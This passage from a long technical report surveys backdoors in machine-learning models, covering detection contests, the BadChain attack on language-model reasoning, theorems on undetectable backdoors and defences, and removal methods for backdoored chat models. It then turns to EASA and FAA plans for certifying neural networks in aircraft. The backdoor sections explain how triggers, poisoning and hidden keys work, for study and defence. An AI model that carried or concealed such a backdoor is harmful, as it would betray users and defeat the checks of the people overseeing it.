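If the weakness is natural, better training data may fix it. If someone planted it, the buyer also has reason to distrust the supplier's other models. Examining the training data would often help the buyer tell which it is, but not always, because a supplier could create the cow problem on purpose by collecting only pictures of cows on grass. Every picture and label would still be genuine.

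TrojAI counted detections of natural trojans as false alarms. Natural trojans were common in the August 2020 round, for which the organisers had not trained the models to resist adversarial examples. A buyer may still want to know about them, and the programme found that some of its detection methods could help developers find and repair ordinary flaws.

### What the contests left out

The organisers released only models that met an accuracy standard. They used 19,264 models and left out 28,235 that either fell short of the standard or were surplus. Clean models on a public download site have not been through this selection, so detectors may raise more false alarms on them.

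Most of the attacks were simple. The triggers in text were particular words or phrases, and no round used a writing style as a trigger. The organisers also left out backdoors built into a network's architecture. The largest models had 9 billion weights, and the programme ended before open-weight reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 appeared. The programme's agents moved around small simulated worlds and did not use language models to operate software. Despite the perfect scores in April 2024, Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved problem, partly because a trigger can be an idea or the context of a conversation.

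*BackdoorLLM* (2024) covers a wider range of attacks on language models, including data poisoning, edits to the weights, changes to a model's internal values as it runs, and attacks on its written reasoning. It also provides seven defences, so researchers can compare them on the same models and tasks. It is a shared set of tests, not a blind contest, so developers can tune a defence to its attacks. According to Reese and colleagues, its results show that backdoors work on many different language models and suggest that larger ones may be more vulnerable to some of them.

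An attack on a model's written reasoning may leave its weights unchanged, in which case scanning them before release would not detect it. In BadChain, one such attack that Reese and colleagues also describe, the attacker adds a false step to the worked examples in a prompt, and the model repeats that step whenever a question contains the trigger. The attack succeeded 97% of the time on average against GPT-4, without any access to its training data or weights. Models that reasoned better were more susceptible.

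## What can be proved, and whether a backdoor can be removed

Contest scores measure only how well existing detectors find the backdoors that the organisers planted. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, for some kinds of network, a more skilful attacker could hide a backdoor from every possible detector, if common assumptions in cryptography hold. A buyer can sometimes disable a backdoor without detecting it, though the guarantees for this are also narrow.

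### Two kinds of undetectability

In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm plants a backdoor and keeps a secret key. With the key, the firm can work out a slight change to any application, such as different final digits in the loan amount, that makes the classifier approve it. The trigger can therefore differ from one application to the next.

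A backdoor is black-box undetectable if someone who can only choose inputs and read the model's outputs can't detect it. It is white-box undetectable if they can't detect it even with the network's design and every weight. More precisely, no efficient algorithm with the given access can tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. An exhaustive search could still succeed, but it would take far too long.

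The black-box theorem covers every classifier. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. The backdoor works like a digital signature, which anyone can check with the public key but only the holder of the private key can produce. The backdoored classifier checks whether part of each input is a valid signature on the rest, and if it is, gives the attacker's answer. The bank could try inputs for years without hitting a valid signature. Someone who saw several altered applications still couldn't use the backdoor on a new one, because old signatures don't reveal how to sign a new document.

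Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from someone who reads the weights. Such a reader might notice the unusual structure but still couldn't find any input that triggers the backdoor.

The white-box theorems cover only two types of network, both with a single hidden layer. The weights leading into that layer are random numbers that training never changes, and the attacker replaces them with numbers that look random but contain a hidden pattern. The first type uses random Fourier features, and its hidden layer applies a cosine. Finding the pattern in this type would mean solving lattice problems, whose difficulty some newer encryption relies on to resist quantum computers. The hidden layer of the second type uses the ReLU function, which turns negative values into zero. The proof for this type assumes that it is hard to find a faint pattern involving only a few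 of many variables, a problem called sparse principal component analysis.

The attacker otherwise follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data. A bank that demanded proof of correct training would also have to check where the random numbers came from. These backdoors are easier to copy than signature-based ones, because the attacker adds the same key to every input. Anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract the original from the altered version to recover the key and reuse it.

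The theorems also limit what a robustness test can establish. If a training method of one of these types guaranteed networks without adversarial examples, an attacker could produce a network that has an adversarial example for every input but that no efficient test could tell from a robust one.

### What the theorems leave open

The 2022 white-box theorems don't cover networks in which training changes every layer, and most networks in practical use are of this kind. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that when honest weights follow a known random distribution, an inspector has a natural baseline for comparison. Weights that depend on the training data have no such simple baseline.

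The theorems also have little bearing on data poisoning. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that poisoning would probably not meet their definition, because spectral methods can often detect it. Their proofs are consistent with the high scores in some TrojAI rounds. The proofs show that a well-hidden backdoor can exist in certain networks, while the contests mostly used backdoors whose makers had not tried to hide them from every inspector.

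An undetectable backdoor can also be of little use. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples for the lattice-based network that are stronger than those the key provides. The 2022 paper did not compare adversarial examples found with and without the key.

Later work covers more networks, but under conditions that few ordinary models meet. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) covers networks trained by any method, provided the developer obfuscates the finished network. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but nobody can work out how. The researchers call their constructions purely theoretical, and the form of obfuscation these require is far too slow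 for practical use. A buyer could also refuse an obfuscated network.

Bogdanov and colleagues cover deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must have fixed random weights that compress the input, the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. For any input, an attacker with the backdoor key can find a different input that produces almost the same output. This might let the attacker pass one face off as another, but it doesn't let them make the network behave however they choose.

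Their result is stronger than the earlier ones because it holds against inspectors with unlimited computing power. If the first layer compresses n numbers to m, then, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors,

ε ≈ √(m/n) and strength ≈ 2^(n/m) / (β√(nm)).

Here ε is the most by which any detector's detection rate can exceed its false positive rate, and β measures how much the later layers can distort distances. The strength measures how much closer together the attacker can bring two outputs than an efficient opponent without the key can. Compressing 10,000 numbers to 100 gives an ε of about 0.1 and a strength of about 10²⁷/β. A detector would then be nearly useless, though it could still do measurably better than guessing.

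| Networks covered | What the inspector sees | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Answers only | One-way functions exist |
| One hidden layer with random Fourier features | Weights and training data | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| One hidden layer with random ReLU features | Weights and training data | Sparse principal component analysis is hard |
| Any network that the developer obfuscates | Weights and design | One-way functions and strong obfuscation exist |
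| Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and two further conditions | All weights | Nothing for hiding the backdoor; hard lattice problems for keeping others from matching it |

Researchers have also begun to adapt these ideas to models in practical use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* applies the sparse-pattern approach to pretrained deep image classifiers. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes an earlier construction for language models, in which no efficient search can find an input that triggers the backdoor, even with access to the weights. That construction is not fully undetectable in the white-box sense, so an inspector may be able to tell that someone has tampered with the model.

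### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

The 2022 theorems concern an inspector who has a model but no suspicious input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied when a defender who checks inputs as they arrive can do better, using a game:

1. The attacker chooses an honest yes-or-no classifier f and a distribution of ordinary inputs.
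2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored classifier that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with f on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary input or the backdoored classifier with the trigger, and has to say which.

The positive results below depend on the trigger being chosen at random, because an attacker who could pick the trigger could easily make the backdoor undetectable. Real attackers usually can pick it, so these results don't protect against an attacker who looks for such a trigger.

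A defender with unlimited computing time has a chance of winning that depends on the VC dimension of the class of classifiers the attacker may use, which is the largest number of inputs to which the class can assign every possible combination of answers. Rules that approve all loans below some limit have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule can reject the smaller of two loans and approve the larger. The defender's best chance of winning is about 1 − c × VC × ε, where c is a constant, and it never falls below one half.

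The defender collects ordinary inputs, labels them with the suspect classifier, and trains a new classifier on them. If the two classifiers disagree on the input being tested, that counts as a vote for a backdoor. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes the majority vote. Each sample has to be small enough that most samples contain no inputs whose answers the backdoor changes. If the backdoor changes the answer for one input in 10,000, a sample of 2,000 has at most a 20% chance of including such an input.

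A backdoor that affects fewer inputs is therefore easier to recognise by this method, because it differs more sharply from what one would predict from the rest of the classifier's behaviour. But a large neural network can have a VC dimension of a billion or more, and the guarantee would then cover only backdoors that change the answer on far fewer than one in a billion ordinary inputs.

Computing time limits the defender further. Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defender can protect any class of classifiers that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. They also proved that no efficient defender can protect the class of all Boolean circuits of moderate size, if one-way functions and strong obfuscation exist. Neural networks can compute the same functions as these circuits, so under the same assumptions no efficient method will work for every network. The proof doesn't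 settle whether one could work for the networks that ordinary training produces.

Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree classifies an input by asking a series of yes-or-no questions. If the input bits are random, only about one input in a billion reaches a particular answer 30 questions deep. A tree of moderate size has few such answers, so ordinary inputs rarely reach them, but a backdoor that affects very few inputs must rely on one of these answers. The defender can therefore reject any input that takes too many questions, which requires no training data and only one run of the tree.

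### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender could remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. The paper compares this to washing your hands without first checking for germs.

The approach comes from a method for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add 37 and 58, the user picks a random number, such as 25, and asks the program for 37 + 25 and 58 − 25. If the answers are correct, they are 62 and 33, and the user then asks for 62 + 33 to get 95. The user never asks for 37 + 58 directly, so a wrong answer to that question does no harm. At least one of the three answers will be wrong up to 39% of the time, but the user can repeat the process with other random numbers and take the most common result.

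The same idea can work for a model that predicts a number, if the true relationship between its inputs and the answer is close to linear. To check the answer for a suspicious input, the defender picks two other inputs that lie on a straight line with it, using a sampling rule that makes each one, taken alone, look like an ordinary random input. The attacker can't corrupt many ordinary answers without visibly reducing the model's accuracy, so the model's answers for these two inputs are probably accurate. The defender extrapolates from them to estimate the answer for the suspicious input, repeats this with other pairs, and takes the median of the estimates.

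For any error limit δ, the method guarantees that its result will almost certainly lie within δ of a reference answer that doesn't depend on the suspect model. This holds for every input, including one the attacker has chosen. The guarantee requires the original model to be accurate to within δ/(20n) on nearly all ordinary inputs, where n is the number of input variables. With 50 variables, keeping the error within 1 requires a model that is normally accurate to within 0.001. A second version of the method loses less accuracy if the noise in the real data is harmless.

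The defender can check the model's accuracy on a random sample, but the shape of the true relationship is harder to check and is usually assumed. Besides linear functions, the proofs cover polynomials and a family that includes shallow decision trees, in each case with a known distribution of inputs. Nobody has shown that recognising a stop sign from its pixels fits any of these descriptions. The method must also take fewer resources than training a new model, since otherwise the buyer could train one instead. For linear functions it needs no labelled data, while training from scratch needs more examples as the number of inputs grows.

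Randomised smoothing resembles the method for linear functions but protects against less. It adds random noise to the input many times and averages the model's answers, so a slight change to the input can't change the result much. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that this disables a backdoor if the attacker's changes to the input are much smaller than the noise. An attacker who knows the noise level can design the backdoor to use larger changes, and adding more noise makes ordinary predictions worse. The 2024 paper adds that an attacker can corrupt every answer near a chosen input. Smoothing would then average many bad answers, whereas the method for linear functions mostly queries the model far from that input.

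### Voting among models trained on separate data

A developer who controls training can limit in advance the effect of poisoned data. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part, and combines the models' predictions by vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part according to its content, so adding or removing one example changes at most one model's vote.

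Suppose that 50 models vote 40 to 10 for "stop sign". Each poisoned example can at worst move one vote from the winner to the other side, which narrows the gap by two. After 15 additions or removals, the vote could be 25 to 25. If ties favour the original winner, the result still stands, so the certificate covers

(40 − 10)/2 = 15 changes.

If ties go the other way, it covers 14. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because the developer has to treat it as a removal and an addition.

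The certificate also applies to a picture that contains a trigger. If the vote on that picture is 40 to 10 and the attacker has made no more than 15 changes, a vote among models trained on the clean data would have given the same answer. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that protection against the backdoor still assumes the trigger wouldn't have fooled the clean models. The certificate doesn't rule out ordinary adversarial examples.

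Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 added images on a standard set of handwritten digits, but against only nine on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Withstanding over 500 changes takes more than 1,000 models, even when their vote is unanimous. The training data is split among them, so each model can learn from at most about 60 of the 60,000 digits. That is enough to recognise digits fairly well, but photographs are much harder. Splitting the data into more parts raises the maximum number of changes that can be certified, but it also makes each model less accurate, and less accurate models disagree more, which narrows the margin of the vote.

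*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains better certificates by splitting the data into smaller pieces and using each piece in several models. There may be little more to gain, because *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, this method and the one it improves on are both within a constant factor of the best possible protection when they use the most data-efficient way of learning.

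These methods would be hard to use for a large language model. To withstand the 250 poisoned documents that backdoored all of Souly and colleagues' models, a developer would need at least 500 models, each trained on a five-hundredth of the text, and would have to run all of them for every answer. There is also no obvious way to take a vote among open-ended replies. A buyer who receives a finished model can't use these methods at all.

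### Pruning, retraining and forgetting

The buyer of a finished model has to rely on practical methods without such guarantees. Pruning disables neurons that seem to serve the backdoor, such as those that respond to a reconstructed trigger. Fine-tuning trains the model further on clean data, and fine-pruning combines the two. In distillation, a second model learns from the first, or from a cleaned version of it, using examples that don't contain the trigger. Reese and colleagues describe a version that needs only 5% of the clean training data. If the defender has reconstructed the trigger, they can also use unlearning, which trains the model to give the correct answer when the trigger is present.

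SEAM, a method from one of the TrojAI teams, doesn't require the trigger. It first trains the model on clean examples with random labels until the model forgets both its ordinary task and the backdoor. It then retrains the model on the ordinary task with a small set of correctly labeled examples. Because those examples don't contain the trigger, the backdoor should not return.

An attacker can make a backdoor survive fine-tuning. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that anyone can convert a network into one of similar size that gives identical answers but that gradient descent, the usual training method, can't change. A buyer who tried to fine-tune such a network would probably notice that it never learns anything new.

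### TrojAI's removal rounds

The contest organisers measured removal by fidelity:

fidelity = ((A₀ − A₁)/A₀) × (C₁/C₀),

where A₀ and A₁ are the attack success rates before and after the treatment, and C₀ and C₁ are the accuracies on clean inputs. A method that cuts the attack success rate from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 90% to 81% scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For a clean model the first factor is set at 1, so only the loss of accuracy counts.

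In a 2024 round on image classifiers, simple pruning scored 0.52 and reduced the clean models' accuracy to 51%. The programme's report gives two scores for the SRI team's best method, 0.94 and 0.97. That method uses a second network, trained on 288 example classifiers, half of them backdoored, to correct the suspect model's internal values as it runs. The attack success rate fell to 7%, but the backdoor stayed in the weights, so anyone who copied the model without the second network would get the backdoor too.

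The results for language models were much worse. The best entry had a fidelity of 0.52, and the trigger still worked 66% of the time on average. A method that changed nothing would have scored about 0.43, because the published averages imply that about three in seven of the models were clean. Another entry brought the attack success rate down to 41%, but its models then answered only 25% of the questions correctly on MMLU, no better than guessing on a multiple-choice test with four options per question.

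### Removal methods for language models in 2026

In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) report better results on backdoors that make a chat model comply with harmful requests. They found that adding the trigger to a harmful request made the model's internal values resemble those for a harmless one. Their method, DeCNIP, searches for tokens that have this effect, identifies the neurons most involved, and disables them. Across six open-weight models, it cut the attack success rate by more than 95% while disabling 0.1% of the neurons. The models kept an average of 97% of their ordinary performance.

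The 95% is a relative reduction, so a backdoor that worked 70% of the time might still work up to 3.5% of the time. The search also depends on the contrast between harmful and harmless requests, so it isn't clear how it would find a backdoor that inserts security flaws into code, where the request is harmless with or without the trigger.

Yu et al. and Antoun et al. also weakened backdoors by disabling small parts of a model, but those parts are much harder to find without the trigger.

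### Whether a low attack success rate means the backdoor is gone

Researchers measure the attack success rate with the trigger they planted, but the model may also respond to others. Li and colleagues made ten variants of each trigger by splitting it into syllables or groups of letters, and found that variants could also produce harmful replies. A treatment that blocks only the original trigger could therefore score well while leaving the attacker with several variants that work.

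The position of the trigger can matter too. One of Li and colleagues' backdoored Llama models complied with 66% of harmful requests when the trigger came first but only 18% when it came last, although they conclude that position makes little difference. Someone who tested only with the trigger last would have badly underestimated the backdoor before any attempt to remove it, and could make the same mistake afterwards.

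Training can also lower the measured rate by making the backdoor more selective, as adversarial training sometimes did in the *Sleeper Agents* experiments. A tester with only approximate triggers would have recorded this as an improvement.

Even an attack success rate of zero proves little if the test is small. Li and colleagues used 50 requests for each trigger position. If none of the 50 succeeded, the true rate could still be about 6%, which may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

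Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor remains an unsolved problem and that defenders can't be certain a treated model is clean. The organisers of their contests had the triggers, so they could measure how much of a backdoor remained. A buyer usually knows neither the trigger nor the target behaviour, so can't calculate an attack success rate before or after treatment. If a buyer has good reason to believe that a model has a backdoor, replacing it with one from a source the attacker couldn't reach is safer than trying to repair it.

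## How aviation authorities propose to approve learned components

An aviation authority can demand much more evidence than the buyer of a downloaded model, because a company that wants to install a neural network in an aircraft has to show how its engineers specified, built and checked it. The existing rules for this are designed for software written by people. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the FAA both accept that neural networks don't fit that description. Both have published plans to address this, but as of October 2026 most are still proposals or guidance.

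### How conventional software earns approval

Suppose a company wants to add a runway detector to a small aircraft. A camera in the nose takes ten pictures a second, and a network marks the four corners of the runway in each one. A display uses the corners to show the pilot whether the aircraft is on the right approach path.

The company begins with a safety assessment, in which engineers list the ways each function could fail and rate how serious each failure would be. ARP4761 is the industry's guide to the assessment methods. Its companion, ARP4754B, explains how engineers use the results to assign a development assurance level (DAL) to each function and to the software and hardware that implement it. Level A is for functions whose failure could be catastrophic. Levels B, C and D are for functions whose failure could be hazardous, major or minor, respectively, and level E is for functions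 whose failure would have no effect on safety.

A pilot who can see the runway can ignore a wrong display, so the engineers might class the failure as major and assign level C. If the same detector steered the aircraft to a landing in fog, an error could destroy the aircraft, so the detector would need level A.

For software that people write, DO-178C calls for engineers at level C and above to write high-level requirements and refine them into low-level ones, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. Reviewers must be able to trace the code back to the low-level requirements, and each test back to the requirement it checks.

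Engineers also measure structural coverage, which is how thoroughly those tests exercise the code. Suppose a program sounds a warning if the aircraft is below 500 feet and its wheels are up. At level C the tests must run every statement, and a single test with both conditions true does that. Level B also needs a test in which the warning stays silent. Level A needs three tests to show that each condition can change the result on its own: one below 500 feet with the wheels up, one below 500 feet with the wheels down, and one above 500 feet with the wheels up.

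If some code never runs during testing, the tests or the requirements are incomplete, or the code shouldn't be there. Suppose a programmer had hidden a line that silenced a warning on a particular date. Tests based on the requirements would probably never run that line, so a reviewer would ask what it was for.

### Where a network breaks the chain

The program that runs a trained network is called inference code. Most of it repeats one calculation for each layer:

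output = max(0, Wx + b),

where x is the layer's input and W and b are numbers that training has set. Every picture passes through the same few lines. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that a single test can therefore achieve 100% coverage. The three are engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace.

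Replacing the trained weights with random numbers would leave coverage at 100%, although the program could no longer find a runway. Coverage measures whether tests run the loops, but the behaviour that matters depends on the values in W and b. A rule that applied on only one date would also be spread through the weights, so a reviewer would have no specific line of code to question.

The requirements are just as hard to refine. The company can write a high-level requirement, such as placing each corner within a certain number of pixels of its true position, but nobody can say what each weight should be, so the training pictures take the place of the low-level requirements. Each labelled picture specifies the right answer for only one input, which leaves the network's correct behavior undefined for pictures that nobody collected.

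The industry analysed this gap early. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), also known as AIR6988, assesses whether the existing standards for aircraft systems, software and hardware suit machine learning. SAE, a US-based standards body, prepared it with EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation equipment. The two bodies' later summary, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), identifies three assumptions behind the standards, none of which holds for a network's weights: engineers work from requirements and models, people design the software so that others can understand and audit it, and source code traces to a functional need.

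According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the analysis showed that traditional methods are not sufficient on their own, but it left most of the existing system in place. The company would still assess safety in the usual way, and its display software would still follow DO-178C.

EASA's approach, which it named learning assurance, moves the checking to the data and the training. Aviation Today (2021) quotes the agency as wanting assurance to cover how correct, complete and representative the data is, as well as the learning itself.

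### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA defines learning assurance as the planned activities that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, and that the resulting component meets its requirements at a stated level of performance. The component must also work on inputs it wasn't trained on (generalisation) and keep working despite small disturbances (robustness).

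Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. Requirements become more detailed down the left side, and tests progress from the smallest parts to the whole system up the right. *CoDANN II* (2021), which EASA wrote with Daedalean, a company developing vision systems for aircraft, describes a W-shaped version for machine learning. The developer works down to training, up to a check of the trained model, down again to build the version that will run on the aircraft, and up through a second set of checks.

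For the runway detector, the first descent starts with a description of how and in what conditions pilots will use it. From this the company derives the operational design domain (ODD) of the network, which might include daylight, paved runways, distances of up to three nautical miles and nothing worse than light rain. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (Werner, 2025) explains that the ODD then guides data collection. If the company divided six such conditions into five ranges each, there would be 15,625 combinations, and 100 pictures of each would total about 1.6 million. Some combinations can't occur and others are rare, so the company has to justify how many pictures it needs of each.

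The company next sets requirements for the data, including how complete it is and how accurately it is labelled, and checks the data against them. Small labelling errors can matter. From three nautical miles, a runway 30 metres wide spans only about 20 pixels in an image 4,000 pixels wide from a camera with a 60-degree horizontal field of view. A corner labelled two pixels out of place is wrong by about a tenth of the runway's width.

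The pictures used in the final tests must be independent of those used in training, and dividing the collection at random does not ensure this. At 60 metres a second, the aircraft moves only six metres between pictures. If the company shuffled all the pictures and set a tenth aside for testing, nearly every test picture would have a near copy in the training set, and the network would score well even if it had only memorised the airports. It would be safer to keep some airports out of training altogether and test on those.

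The company then chooses and records the network's design, the training settings and the measures of success before training begins. EASA wants enough documentation for an auditor to trace a model from the raw data to the final version. The company must also identify the hardware and software it trains on, but it needs to qualify those tools, or prove that they are trustworthy, only if it wants to rely on them as evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA prefers applicants to rely on the training environment as little as possible, so most of the evidence has to come from checks on the data and the finished model.

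The company checks the trained model at the middle peak of the W, before anyone adapts it for the aircraft. It measures the model's performance on the independent pictures and tests it with noise and unusual conditions. One of EASA's objectives is to quantify a generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse the model may do on new inputs than on those already seen. Like the 3/n bound, this limit normally covers only inputs like those in the tests, so conditions missing from the collected pictures usually fall outside the guarantee. EASA supported a research project, MLEAP, to find practical ways of meeting this and related objectives.

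Engineers and auditors also have to understand the model well enough to investigate its mistakes, and pilots need to understand its output. EASA accepts that nobody may be able to fully explain a network's inner workings, but in that case it expects additional safety measures. For the runway detector, one such measure might be a runtime monitor that removes the guidance from the display when an image looks unlike the training data.

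The second descent of the W turns the trained model into one that can run on the aircraft's computer. Developers often shrink the weights, for example by storing each as an 8-bit number. If those numbers cover the range from −1 to 1 in steps of about 0.0078, a weight of 0.037 becomes 0.039. One such change is harmless, but millions of them could move the predicted position of a corner by a pixel or two. The company must document every conversion and show that it doesn't make the model worse.

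It then tests the converted model on the hardware that will fly. If it later replaces the processor, the approval doesn't automatically carry over, so it has to analyse which of the earlier evidence still holds.

In the remaining steps, an independent check covers the data and the learning process. The company then verifies the requirements it set for the network, and finally those of the system that contains it. Suppose the detector is wrong in one picture out of 100. With ten pictures a second, it makes a mistake every ten seconds on average, so the system might change the guidance only when three pictures in a row agree. Successive pictures are nearly identical, so a shadow that causes one mistake will probably cause another. All three pictures will therefore probably be wrong more often than the one time in a million expected if mistakes were independent. For this reason, tests of the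 whole system need to use complete approaches rather than isolated pictures.

EASA also expects the system to record data in service, so that the company can monitor its safety and investigators can reconstruct an accident.

### The human's role

EASA also classifies applications into four levels by what the human does. EASA (2026) describes these levels in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. The examples in the table apply the levels to the runway detector.

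| Level | Relationship between human and system | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system gathers or analyses information without a direct user or any link to decisions | Sorting recorded approach pictures after a flight |
| 1 | The system assists a human who observes, analyses or decides | Showing the pilot the approach path |
| 2 | The system makes decisions or acts while a human oversees it | Steering the approach while the pilot supervises |
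| 3 | The system operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Landing an aircraft with no pilot on board |

This level and the DAL measure different things. A display that only assists the pilot is at Level 1 both on a clear day and in fog. But a pilot who can't see the runway may have no way to notice that the display is wrong, so its failure could be catastrophic and it would need DAL A. EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, because people can trust a system too much or too little. The human's task has to be realistic, with suitable training, alerts and a way to take over.

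EASA will at first accept only applications in which no learned component needs DAL A or B. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that an applicant can't claim a lower level for the network just because it is a small part of a larger system. The components must also be trained on labelled examples before they enter service (offline supervised learning). The clear-weather detector would qualify, but the one used for landing in fog would not.

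### The joint industry standard

EASA's objectives allow for an industry standard on how to meet them. SAE and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to write one, with members from industry, universities and the authorities. SAE calls the draft ARP6983, and EUROCAE calls the same text ED-324.

The standard covers the development of learned components for aircraft and air traffic control. It applies to a "machine learning constituent", which is one or more models together with the data processing needed to run them. For the runway detector, the constituent would include the network and the code that crops and resizes each picture. The camera and the display would stay under the existing standards.

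The first issue of the standard covers only offline supervised learning, up to DAL C in aircraft and the equivalent levels on the ground. If the safety assessment calls for a higher level, the company can't use the standard. SAE International and EUROCAE describe this limit as a safeguard against the uncertainties of a new technology. Intentionally or not, the limit also reflects how much testing could contribute. By the 3/n rule, 300,000 hours without a failure would support the target of 10⁻⁵ per hour for a major failure. A large programme of flights and simulations could conceivably reach that figure, but not the three billion hours needed to support the target for a catastrophic failure.

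The committee treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. It also treats safety as meeting performance thresholds while accepting some errors. These positions are compatible only if "correct" means that the model meets its thresholds, since even a qualified runway detector will misplace some corners. A conventional program that gave wrong answers at a known rate would normally have a bug that needed fixing.

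ED-324 is behind schedule. The first SAE ballot on the draft ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited more from August 2025, when the committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, the working group's page, still lists ED-324 as a draft, now due on 31 December 2026. The planned collection of worked examples has slipped from the second quarter of 2026 to June 2027, so the first companies to apply the standard may have to work without it.

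Once ED-324 is published, EASA could recognise it as an acceptable means of compliance, a method the agency agrees will satisfy a rule. Recognition is not automatic, and applicants can normally propose other methods. EASA has followed the committee's work closely and expects to draw on it in completing its own guidance. But the first issue of the standard leaves out human factors and information security, both of which EASA's guidance covers, so a company that followed ED-324 would still have to address them separately. The committee has started separate work on both subjects.

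### From concept paper to rule

EASA's most detailed published guidance, apart from drafts, is Issue 02 of its concept paper, which appeared in March 2024 and covers Levels 1 and 2. EASA states in it that the objectives are not yet definitive or detailed guidance, and that following them doesn't guarantee approval. EASA can still apply them to a particular aircraft or piece of equipment, so they can bind an individual applicant before they become general rules. It does this through a certification review item, which records a difficult question and how the applicant will resolve it, or through a special condition, which is an additional requirement for that project alone. According to its May 2023 roadmap, EASA was already using its concept papers this way.

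Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals under this arrangement by the end of 2025. EASA's conference paper of September 2026 lists the agency's recent work on AI but mentions no such approvals.

EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 on 10 November 2025 to turn the guidance into general rules. The notice responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It proposes common specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. These cover only Level 1 and 2 systems that learn from data. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the agency wants to encourage controlled experiments with AI in lower-risk areas.

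The common specifications alone don't settle what each part of aviation must do. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for this rulemaking, lists more than a dozen regulations that may need amending, on subjects from aircraft design to air traffic controller licensing. EASA planned a second notice for 2026, but the conference paper of September 2026 mentions only the first. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, from the same month, reports that comments on the first notice had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses.

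On 3 June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards) and symbolic AI (which reasons with explicit rules) (EASA, 2026). It is the last concept paper in the current roadmap. Waller's November 2025 slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, date the present phase of consolidation and rulemaking from 2024 to 2027 and list visual landing among the uses EASA is considering.

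### The FAA's approach through individual projects

The FAA has chosen to learn from individual applications before writing general standards for machine learning. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* starts from existing rules, which require any aircraft system, whether designed or trained, to perform its intended function without creating an unacceptable hazard. The roadmap proposes new methods only where existing ones prove inadequate.

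The FAA acknowledges a gap in conventional assurance, which requires designers to explain a network in more detail than they readily can. The agency's machine-learning page, *Technical Discipline*, goes further and states that assurance of machine-learning systems cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance.

The roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in service, and says that the two need different methods. The runway detector is learned AI, because its weights change only when the company releases a new version. Evidence about a learning system could go out of date as soon as the system changed. The FAA also insists that the people who design and maintain a system remain responsible for it, and therefore avoids calling AI a "copilot".

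According to the roadmap, the newest standards for collision avoidance equipment already replace hand-designed scenarios with weighted risk models that engineers developed using machine learning.

For a new kind of component, the FAA and the applicant agree on the evidence in an issue paper, which records an unusual certification question and its resolution. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early example from Collins Aerospace, where one of them works. The company developed a small network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It chose this function because it carries little risk, since the pilot can ignore the advice and the function is only at DAL D.

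Collins began with a white paper that described the network and its ODD, the training data and procedure, and the test results. The company and the FAA then agreed on how this kind of evidence could satisfy the airworthiness requirements, and the FAA approved the issue paper. That approval covers the method of showing compliance but does not certify any product.

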